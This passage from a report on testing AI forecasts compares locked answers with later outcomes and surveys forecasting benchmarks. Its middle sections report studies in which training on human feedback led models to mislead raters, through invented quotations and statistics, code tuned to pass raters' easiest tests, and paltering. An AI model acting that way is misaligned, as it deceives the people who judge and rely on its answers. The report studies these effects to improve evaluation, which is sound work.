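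If a model is retired before day 365, the tester can still score its locked answers, so the final result won't be affected. But the tester can no longer run the model beside its successor, repeat a question to see how much its answers vary, or find out whether a different prompt would have prevented a mistake. Whole systems can also become impossible to rerun within a year. Paleka and colleagues wanted to include a forecasting system that Halawi and colleagues had described in February 2024, but by December they could not reproduce it because it depended on a Google News service that was no longer available.

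A tester can keep an open-weight model's files, along with the software and search results the model used. For other models, the tester depends on the developer to keep retired versions running, at least for researchers and until those versions' forecasts resolve. If the developer hasn't committed to this, it is safest to collect everything in the first three days, including repeated runs and the longest-range forecasts.

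## Which kinds of task can be checked this way

A question can be checked this way only if some event will settle its answer. For example, Bosse and colleagues generated a question asking whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve reproxalap, an eye drop, for dry eye disease by 31 December 2025. The question meets four conditions. It has a definite answer, since the agency either approves the drug by that date or doesn't. A public source will settle it, since the agency announces its approvals. The wait is no longer than about three months. The wording names the drug, the disease and the deadline, which leaves little room for dispute.

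A patient would be more likely to ask whether reproxalap is a good treatment for dry eyes. That question has no deadline and no source that settles it. Two doctors who agree on every trial result may still answer differently, because one worries more about side effects.

The source also has to show when something did not happen. For a major event, such as an American attack on Greenland, a lack of news reports is usually enough, but it is weaker evidence for an obscure one. One question in the same set asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders. The list is public, but the Gemini agents that resolved the questions relied on web searches, found no report of the additions and got the answer wrong. Another question asked whether the Department of Transportation would list any road-safety grants on its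 website between mid-October and the end of December. The Gemini agent looked at the current page, saw an update date within that period and resolved the question on that basis. Claude Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page. A tester can avoid this problem by saving the page at the start and end of the period.

Even a question that meets all four conditions may fail to measure skill. The roll of a fair die has a definite, public result, but research cannot improve the forecast. Bosse and colleagues take the same view of questions about whether a share price will pass a certain level, because nobody should be expected to beat an efficient market consistently.

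### Common uses of AI

Most requests to a chat model contain something an event or a mechanical check could settle, along with something it couldn't.

| Use | What a tester can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Who holds an office on a given date | Why that person got the job |
| Research prediction | Which of two catalysts gives the higher yield | Whether the experiment was worth doing |
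| Code | Whether the program passes the tests for a new problem | Whether other programmers can maintain it |
| Summary | Whether names and figures match the original | Whether it kept the points that matter |
| Medical advice | Whether the patient's blood pressure is below a set level in eight weeks | Whether another drug would have worked better |
| Legal advice | Whether the court dismisses the claim by June | Whether the client should have settled |
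| Plan | Whether each stage finishes on time | Whether a different plan would have done better |
| Essay | Any dated predictions it makes | Whether the argument is good |
| Moral judgement | Predictions about consequences | Whether the consequences justify the act |

This method works best for factual questions and research predictions, although referees still have to check a long proof. Code can be tested immediately if the problem is new, but the tests check only for faults their writer thought of. Waiting doesn't help in checking a summary, because a reader can immediately compare its details with the original text in the prompt, and no later event will show whether the model included the right ones.

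Medical and legal advice is difficult to check because the outcomes are often in private records, and only the option the person chose has an outcome. Suppose a model advises a client to refuse a settlement of $50,000, and the client goes on to win $80,000 in court. The advice could still have been bad. If the chance of winning was 40% and losing meant getting nothing, going to trial was worth only $32,000 on average. A tester can ask the model for the probability of winning in several hundred similar cases and score those forecasts. That would test an important part of the advice, but not how the model weighs a client's fear of losing everything.

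The public questions closest to legal work are about what institutions will do. Bosse and colleagues' set has 150 questions about court cases and investigations, such as whether prosecutors would file a new indictment against the former FBI director James Comey by the end of 2025. Someone facing charges would want that prediction, but would also want advice on how to respond, which these questions don't test.

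Plans are also harder to check, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a team sees a forecast that its product will be ready in May instead of March, it may relax and finish in May.

With essays and moral judgements, a tester can check only the factual claims they rely on. An essay in favour of a higher minimum wage may predict that employment will not fall. A tester can check that prediction against official figures, but the figures can't settle how many job losses higher pay would justify.

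### What existing tests cover

Current forecasting tests cover only a small part of the tasks that meet the conditions. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's question bank, of which 3,353 concerned security and defence. Of these, 3,220 came from the conflict database ACLED. A typical ACLED question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Like the other dataset questions, the ACLED questions follow a few basic templates.

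Conflict data affects the scores less than its share of the question bank suggests. According to *ForecastBench*, the program draws the same number of questions from each source, regardless of how many each has in the bank. If the 250 dataset questions in a current round are divided evenly among five sources, about 50 come from ACLED, or a tenth of the round. The templates used for dataset questions affect the scores more, because these questions make up half of every round and, according to Dominus, half of the overall score.

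The market questions have a different skew. Of the 2,027 in the same count, 551 (27%) were about sport and only 82 (4%) about healthcare and biology. Paleka and colleagues attribute such imbalances to the interests of each platform's users. Polymarket has many questions about sports results and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold has personal ones such as "Will I go to the gym today?"

ForecastBench's questions are also all yes-or-no. Metaculus staff write and select FutureEval's questions and, by Metaculus's account, largely avoid entertainment. These questions take more forms, and Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the mix as 56% yes-or-no, 31% numeric and 13% multiple choice. For a numeric question, a bot has to say how likely each range of values is. *Futurex Online*, another set of questions for AI agents, includes some that require a single exact figure, such as the number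 of diabetes-treatment items dispensed in England in 2025/26. A single figure is easy to check but doesn't show how sure the model was.

The question format can change the result. In mid-2025 the Metaculus bot team scored −14.8 against the professionals on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric questions and −32.9 on multiple choice. A test with only yes-or-no questions would have made the bots look closer to the professionals than they were. By spring 2026 the scores were −2.5, +3.5 and −5.0 respectively, so the bots were ahead on numeric questions. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, since the spring multiple-choice score is based on nine questions.

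The Forecasting Research Institute scheduled ForecastBench's updated dataset questions and its new quantile questions for autumn 2026. A quantile question asks for values instead of a probability, such as the price that a forecaster thinks oil has a 90% chance of being below. The institute appears not to have announced either launch by early December.

Both tests also leave out some of the work that professional forecasters do for clients. Good Judgment mentions revising a forecast as news arrives, which the main FutureEval tournaments don't require. Metaculus runs a separate series, Market Pulse, in which bots have to keep their forecasts up to date.

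### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Metaculus presents its scores as a guide to how far people can trust an AI system's estimate that an event is likely or a risk is negligible. The scores are a reasonable guide for events like those in its questions. Using them to judge other kinds of advice requires evidence that models which forecast well also give good advice of those kinds.

Among the models tested in 2024, *ForecastBench* found that those with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena tended to forecast better. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one they prefer. The correlation between a model's Arena rating and its Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.68. On the fitted line, an extra 100 rating points went with a Brier score about 0.03 lower. The correlation between Brier score and the amount of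 computing used in training was −0.67, but it was only just statistically significant.

In the study of consistency checks, scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU were less closely related to forecasting performance. Within a family of models, though, the larger one tends to forecast better. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, where lower scores are better, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini 0.155, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.165 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Both models in each pair used the same research, so the difference came from the final judgement.

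A correlation across models can help someone choose between models, but it is much less useful for judging a particular piece of advice. Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.12 and gives sound medical advice 90% of the time, while another scores 0.16 and gives sound advice 80% of the time. A patient who knows only the Brier scores would be right to prefer the first model, but one in ten of its answers is still wrong, and the patient can't tell which from the score.

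The correlation may also have a common cause, since larger training runs probably improve both forecasting and conversation. Narrow training on forecasting questions could improve forecasting without improving conversation. Even among the 2024 models, the correlation was −0.68, so Arena ratings accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in Brier scores.

Researchers can't test whether forecasting scores predict the correctness of moral or strategic advice, because they have no independent measure of that correctness. For tasks with no outcome to check, the usual measure is people's approval, as in Chatbot Arena. Forecasting scores could correlate strongly with approval without predicting correctness.

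Even within forecasting, skill at one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. The first ForecastBench round also included pairs of questions, for which a model had to give the probability of every combination of outcomes. The events in a pair could be unrelated, such as a record high for the US stock market and a World Cup win for Spain, or closely linked, such as a record high and a recession. On single questions, the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.026 in Brier score. On a set that included pairs, the gap was 0.054. The superforecasters had not answered the pairs, so the researchers multiplied their separate probabilities as if the events were unrelated. The models could have done the same with their own forecasts. If newer models still have this weakness, it would matter for planning, because plans depend on several things happening together.

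### Questions generated from news

Programs can widen the range of topics by writing questions from news reports. Of the 1,499 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set, 22.5% were about regulatory and policy actions, the largest group, while 11.7% were about macroeconomics and markets, 10.0% about court cases and 5.6% about extreme weather. When GPT-5.2 compared random pairs of questions from the same topic, it rated 70% of the pairs completely different and only 2% close variations. By this measure the set is much more varied than one built from templates, though a language model's rating is a rough guide.

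Drawing questions from the news also skews the set. It has 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and no separate group for science or technology apart from space launches. Many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out a plan it had announced within three months. The answer was almost always No, so a model could do well on these questions by learning that large institutions act slowly.

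Good Judgment reports that in its own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on non-existent data, had ambiguous rules or missed the political context. Bosse and colleagues' method discarded almost nine in ten drafts, which partly supports this. A question that passes their filters is clear and worth forecasting, but a minister or company director may not need the answer.

Metaculus fully automates its two-week MiniBench contests, which have about 60 questions each. It expects them to be slightly noisier than its main tournament.

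### Conditional questions

Advice usually depends on a choice, so the method could naturally be extended to questions about what will happen if someone makes that choice. Bosse and colleagues call questions of the form "If policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" perhaps the most promising direction for future work. Their set already contains at least one, which asks whether at least three states will pay to keep national parks open if a federal government shutdown occurs between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A shutdown had already begun on 1 October, so the question needs a rule for whether a shutdown already under way counts.

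The tester has to discard a conditional question if its condition isn't met. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, only about one question in five can be scored. The comparison between the 70% and 60% forecasters, which needed 660 questions, would then need about 3,300.

A good score on conditional questions also doesn't prove that a model can predict the effects of a decision. It might forecast a 60% chance of rising unemployment if a government passes a stimulus package and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Both forecasts can be accurate even if the package causes no job losses, because governments tend to pass such packages when the economy is already weakening. To test the effect itself, someone would have to assign the choice at random, which a company can do with two web pages but a government can rarely do with a law.

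### Splitting a long answer

A tester can extract the claims in a long answer that later events will settle, and score those instead of the whole answer. Suppose a bakery owner asks in December 2026 whether to take a loan with a fixed or a variable interest rate. The model recommends the variable rate. It explains that inflation has been falling and will be below 2.5% by March, so the central bank will cut rates at least twice by the end of June, which will soon make the bakery's payments lower than under the fixed offer. It adds that the variable loan has no penalty for early repayment, and that this flexibility suits a young business.

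| Claim | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Inflation has been falling | Looks up the published figures now |
| Inflation will be below 2.5% by March | Asks for a probability and uses the first official figure for March 2027 |
| At least two rate cuts by the end of June | Asks for a probability and checks the central bank's announcements |
| The cuts will come because inflation is lower | Can't settle this from the two outcomes |
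| Payments will "soon" be lower | Replaces "soon" with July 2027 and compares the bank statement with the fixed offer |
| No penalty for early repayment | Reads the contract now |
| Flexibility suits a young business | Can't settle this without agreeing what "suits" means |
| Take the variable rate | Can compare the costs at the end of the loan, but not settle whether the risk was worth taking |

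Changing "soon" to July is an interpretation, since "soon" could also mean next winter. Asking the model to give a date or confirm the wording is safer than guessing.

An argument can be wrong even if every forecast in it comes true. If inflation falls and the bank cuts rates twice, both forecasts will look good, but the bank may have acted because unemployment was rising. The probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If the model gives 80% to the inflation claim and 60% to the rate cuts, the chance of both must be between 40% and 60%, and it is 48% if the two are unrelated. An argument can therefore consist of claims that are each likely, yet have less than a 50% chance that all of them are true.

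The final recommendation is unusually easy to check here, because the bank's offer lists the cost of the rejected loan. If the owner had asked whether to open a second shop and then decided against it, nobody could look up what that shop would have earned. Even with the loans, the one that turned out cheaper may have been the wrong choice if the owner could not have survived a rise in rates.

Bosse and colleagues' work provides some indirect evidence that programs could do this splitting. Their system drafted questions from 2,500 texts, 500 of which were written explanations of forecasts for large companies' revenue in 2030 and 2035. It used these long-range arguments to write questions that would resolve within about three months. But the system used the texts only as inspiration, and the researchers didn't measure how much of each argument the questions covered. Coverage matters because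 a splitter that picks only the easiest claims would make an answer look better tested than it is.

Breaking up questions may also improve the forecasts themselves. In one test, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions for each of 500 main ones, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. When Gemini 3 Pro received these results, its Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of resamples of the data, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The smaller questions may have captured what the main ones depended on, but they also came with extra research, gathered two days after the original material, which alone could explain the gain.

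## Whether later outcomes expose answers that merely sound convincing

Until a forecast's outcome is known, readers have to judge it mostly by the argument behind it. To measure how often these arguments mislead people, a tester can lock each answer with its rationale, ask raters whether they approve of the answer before the question resolves, and then compare their approvals with the outcomes.

Once the outcomes are known, evaluators can compare two releases on how often people approve their answers, how often the answers are right, and how often people approve wrong answers. If approval rises by ten percentage points from one release to the next and correctness rises by two, most of the gain in approval does not reflect a gain in correctness.

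The raters shouldn't know which release produced an answer, and no rater should see the same question twice. It also helps to show some raters the answers without the rationales. The difference in approval between the two groups then shows the effect of the rationales.

### An experiment from 2024

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison using answer keys instead of future events. They tested small models, with about seven billion weights each, to see whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing.

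In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In a programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, using their own test cases if they wished. For each task, the raters judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after the training, without knowing which version had written them. An answer counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident in it.

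The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model (a second model that predicts human judgements) based on ratings of similar arguments, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | False approval rate before training | False approval rate after |
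|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Raters checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so the raters had not become careless.

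The wrong answers had become harder to catch. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model invented quotations with economic statistics, and a rater commented that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In the programming task, one program written by the trained model passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to read, so the raters could find the error.

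### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique posted in December 2025. They had planned to build on the experiment but found that its software cut the reading passages to about 480 tokens during training. When they used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the originals, it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received none of the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

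Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, corrected these faults, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the level of guessing. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in the original set-up, so the original result depended partly on the older model or the prompt.

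The researchers did not repeat the human ratings, so the false approval rate among the 28% of answers that were still wrong could have risen or fallen. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that such cuts are common outside the richest laboratories. They had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers but doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens in practice.

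The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore best read as an example of what can happen when the training signal can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That condition is unrealistic for a reading test but normal for forecasts, which nobody can check when they are made. A reward model trained on people's approval of forecasts would have the same limitation, although a forecasting model trained with it could still look for real evidence, which Wen and colleagues' model mostly could not.

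Two more recent papers found related effects without using later outcomes. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%. In the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected truths). These results measure misleading language, which a correct answer can also contain. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only to persuade can begin to misbehave without being told to.

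### How explanations change approval

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several forms of explanation. The researchers showed 125 people DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The false approval rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

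| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

People who saw an argument for the answer approved more right answers and more wrong ones. Only seeing arguments both for and against clearly led people to approve more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the gap between 58% and 47% could be chance.

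Palod and colleagues use a different measure, false trust, which is the share of approved answers that are wrong. False trust was higher with no explanation (47.3%) than with a one-sided argument (43.9%), because people who saw the argument also approved many right answers. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people approve, was higher with the argument. False trust is the right measure for deciding how far to trust an approved answer, but a tester who wants to know whether raters are approving wrong answers more often needs the false approval rate.

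A tester who wants to know what convinces people has to ask people. Language models would be cheaper raters, but they react differently to arguments. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected plausibility ratings from people and language models for answers to common-sense questions. AI-written arguments for the correct answers raised the average ratings that language models gave those answers, but not the ratings that people gave.

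### Ratings of forecasters' rationales

The largest comparison with real outcomes uses rationales that people wrote. Karvetski and colleagues analysed a forecasting tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, forecasters on a separate platform who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions read selected rationales as tips and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded very short rationales, those with fewer than three ratings, and questions that weren't yes-or-no, which left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

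A forecast's accuracy score was the crowd's Brier score minus its own, where the crowd's forecast was the median of the previous 11 forecasts. A rationale's average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with this score but 0.62 with the square root of the rationale's word count, even though forecasts with longer rationales were no more accurate.

The ratings were somewhat useful for spotting bad forecasts. When the researchers sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by rating, accuracy improved from the lowest group to the third. It did not differ significantly between the fourth and sixth groups or between the seventh and ninth, so a very high rating was no better a sign of accuracy than a fairly high one.

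Karvetski and colleagues also compared forecasters' average ratings with their accuracy over the season, and found a correlation of 0.40 among the 141 people with at least ten rated rationales. Ratings were a much better guide to which forecasters were accurate than to which individual forecasts were.

Chance explains part of this difference. Suppose each event has a true 70% chance of happening. Half the forecasters always say 70%, the other half always say 60%, and the crowd forecast is 65%. A perfect rater would give every 70% forecast a high rating and every 60% forecast a low one. The table shows how those ratings would correlate with three measures of accuracy.

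| Measure of accuracy | Correlation with perfect ratings |
|---|---|
| Brier score of one forecast | 0.03 |
| Brier score of one forecast, relative to the crowd | 0.11 |
| The same, averaged over 100 independent questions | 0.74 |

The better forecasts score 0.01 better on average, so each group is 0.005 from the overall average. But the outcome of a single event moves a forecast's score relative to the crowd by about 0.046 in either direction. The correlation is therefore 0.005 / √(0.005² + 0.046²), or about 0.11. Averaging over 100 questions divides the 0.046 by ten and leaves the 0.005 unchanged. It also evens out disagreements between raters. These were common in the tournament, where the ratings of pairs who had judged at least 100 of the same rationales had an average correlation of only 0.33.

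A correlation of 0.07 is therefore not as poor as it looks, but better ratings were possible even with the role chance played. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same rationales for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as relying on gut feeling or citing past cases. They combined these scores using weights fitted to earlier seasons, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Extreme confidence was one of the stronger signs of an inaccurate forecast, but the human raters had hardly penalised it.

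The comparison with GPT-4o wasn't entirely fair to the raters, however. Only GPT-4o had the probability that each forecaster had submitted, so the raters couldn't judge whether the rationale matched the forecast, which was one of the most useful patterns. GPT-4o's training data also covered the period of the tournament, so it may have included some of the outcomes.

The second dataset avoids the problem of known outcomes because its 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's stated cutoff. People wrote 42,809 rationales for these questions, and other participants rated how helpful each one was. The ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.33 with the accuracy of forecasters, a much smaller gap than between 0.07 and 0.40. On single forecasts, the ratings did slightly better than GPT-4o's scores, which had a correlation of 0.16. Part of the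 reason may be that the forecasters predicted quantities instead of yes-or-no events, so each outcome showed how far off they were. Longer rationales still tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.53 between the ratings and the square root of the word count.

The raters in both datasets judged usefulness or helpfulness, and a rationale can be useful to another forecaster even if its conclusion is wrong. To measure how often raters approve wrong answers, a tester has to ask them directly whether each answer is right.

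### The same comparison for AI rationales

AI rationales may be harder to judge than those of the tournament's forecasters, many of whom wrote only a few sentences. The median rationale in the main analysis was 35 words long, even after the researchers had excluded those of fewer than ten words. A language model can easily produce a long, factual and orderly case for any forecast, so the features that raters rewarded are even weaker evidence of the forecast's accuracy.

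The closest published comparison appears to be *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a forecasting benchmark built on the prediction market Kalshi. A language model scored five models' rationales from 1 to 5 on their use of sources, reasoning, how well the forecast followed from the reasoning, and similar criteria. A table in the paper lists the average scores beside the models' Brier scores.

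| Model | Reasoning score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The best and worst models are the same on both measures, but Gemini comes second for reasoning and fourth for accuracy. The three models in the middle are too close to rank with confidence on either measure. Their reasoning scores differ by at most 0.16, while the average scores people gave when they rated 170 of the predictions with the same instructions differed from the judge's by up to about 0.5.

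These scores are averages for whole models, so they don't show whether a highly rated rationale was more likely to come with a correct forecast. The accuracy scores also cover 1,367 events, while the reasoning scores cover a sample of 100. An approve-then-resolve test would record both scores for every answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives the same 200 yes-or-no questions to two releases of a model and collects approvals before the outcomes are known. The figures in this table are invented.

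| | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 120 | 124 |
| Right answers that raters approved | 96 | 102 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 76 |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 36 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 66% | 76% |
| False approval rate | 45% | 66% |

The false approval rate has risen by about 21 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the variation due to chance, is

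√(0.45 × 0.55 / 80 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 76) ≈ 0.078

or 7.8 points. The rise is about 2.7 standard errors, and if the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur less than once in a hundred tests. This treats every judgement as independent. If a few raters judged most of the answers, or one event settled many of the questions, the result would be less certain.

A newer release can have a higher false approval rate without arguing more persuasively, because it makes fewer obvious mistakes. Suppose 40 of the older release's 80 mistakes were obvious and raters approved four of them, while the other 40 were subtle and raters approved 32. The false approval rate would be 36 out of 80, or 45%. If the newer release avoided 30 of the obvious mistakes and changed nothing else, raters would approve one of the ten remaining obvious mistakes and the same 32 subtle ones. The rate would rise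 to 33 out of 50, or 66%.

In that case, correctness would have risen from 60% to 75%, but in the table it rose only to 62%. It is still safer to calculate both rates on the questions that both releases got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. This leaves fewer answers to compare, so the tester needs more questions.

### When a wrong forecast deserved approval

Even with this precaution, the false approval rate counts every failed forecast that raters approved as their mistake. If a model gave each of 200 events a 70% chance, and no one could have given a better estimate, about 60 of the forecasts would still fail. Raters who approved all 200 would have a false approval rate of 100%, even though they made no errors of judgement.

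As with the Nigerian strike, a single outcome can't show whether the raters were misled or the forecast was unlucky. In a false proof, by contrast, the fault is always somewhere in the text. First Proof's referees, for example, found gaps behind phrases such as "standard arguments".

Over many questions, a tester can allow for bad luck by comparing the number of approved forecasts that failed with the number their probabilities implied. Suppose the older release gave its 132 approved answers an average probability of 72%. About 37 of them should have failed, and 36 did. If the newer release gave its 152 approved answers an average of 80%, about 30 should have failed, but 50 did. The standard error is at most about five, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the 20 extra failures. Raters found the newer release's answers convincing even though their probabilities were too high on average.

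This check only detects overconfidence. A model that answered 50% to every question in a balanced set would pass, however little it knew. Comparing its Brier scores with a crowd's would reveal the problem, because an informed crowd will score better than a model that always answers 50%. The comparison also removes much of the effect of luck, since an unexpected event usually worsens the crowd's score too. In the example with forecasts of 70% and 60%, subtracting the crowd's score reduced the variation in the 70% forecast's score from 0.183 to 0.046.

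The tester can then compare the approved forecasts with the rejected ones to find out whether the raters could tell good forecasts from bad ones at all. If both groups do equally well against the crowd, the raters' approval was no guide to accuracy. When scores relative to the crowd have a standard deviation of 0.1, the tester needs about 400 forecasts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02.

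The crowd is a useful standard only if the model's argument hasn't persuaded it too. A forecast that scores worse than the crowd's on one question may still have been the better forecast. If the Nigerian union had gone on strike, the forecast of 72% would have scored 0.08 and FutureSearch's 30% would have scored 0.49. So a tester can estimate how often raters were misled, but usually can't tell which answers misled them.

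### Right answers with bad reasons

A poor forecast can also come true by luck. A rater who rejects a prediction because its main source doesn't exist has judged it well, but if the event happens anyway, comparing the rating with the outcome counts the rejection as a mistake.

To separate these cases, a tester has to score the reasons as well as the outcome. Chi and colleagues do this in WORLDREASONER, a backtesting benchmark of 345 questions. A model submits a probability and its sources. In some set-ups it can search for earlier articles, and in some it also draws a causal graph, a diagram of the events it expects to influence the outcome.

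After each question resolved, another AI system collected articles about what happened and built a reference graph of the events that led to the outcome. The benchmark has three scores. The outcome score shows whether the forecast was right. The evidence score is the share of the model's sources that also appear in the reference collection. The reasoning score is the share of the reference graph's five most important events that the model's own graph included and dated to within seven days.

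The table compares correct and incorrect forecasts, combining the results of six models.

| Set-up | Evidence score, correct | Evidence score, incorrect | Reasoning score, correct | Reasoning score, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | – | – | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, no graph | 63.7% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Search and graph | 62.6% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Evidence up to the day before resolution | 70.1% | 64.8% | 15.0% | 12.9% |

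Without search, models that answered correctly had identified hardly more of the important events than those that answered incorrectly. Correct and incorrect forecasts differed most clearly in the evidence scores of models that both searched and drew a graph, but even there, almost half the sources behind incorrect forecasts were relevant. A rater who checked the sources would have found many of these wrong answers well supported.

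Drawing the graph didn't make the answers more accurate. Models were right 68.8% of the time with search alone and 64.4% with search and a graph. Chi and colleagues suggest that models can find the relevant events but have difficulty estimating a probability from them.

The evidence and reasoning scores are approximate. When people checked 492 of the events in the reference graphs, they accepted 68% and rejected 23% for factual errors such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. A model also loses credit if it cites a different article about the same event. Because the reference graphs show what turned out to matter, a forecaster who sensibly considered a threat that never materialised gets no credit for it.

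A model can also give a right answer from memory, without good reasons. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 69.2% on all 120 questions and 52.7% without those that had opened before its stated cutoff. The published percentages imply that 55 questions remained and that GPT-5.4 had answered about 83% of the 65 removed ones correctly. It may have remembered some of those outcomes, but the removed questions may also have been easier, so the drop of 16.5 points doesn't measure memory alone.

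A model can't have memorized outcomes that arrive after its release, but it can still be right by luck or cite a source that doesn't support its claim. Raters can check the sources as soon as the answers are locked. If they record what they find separately from whether they approve of the answer, the tester can later count how many correct answers relied on bad evidence.
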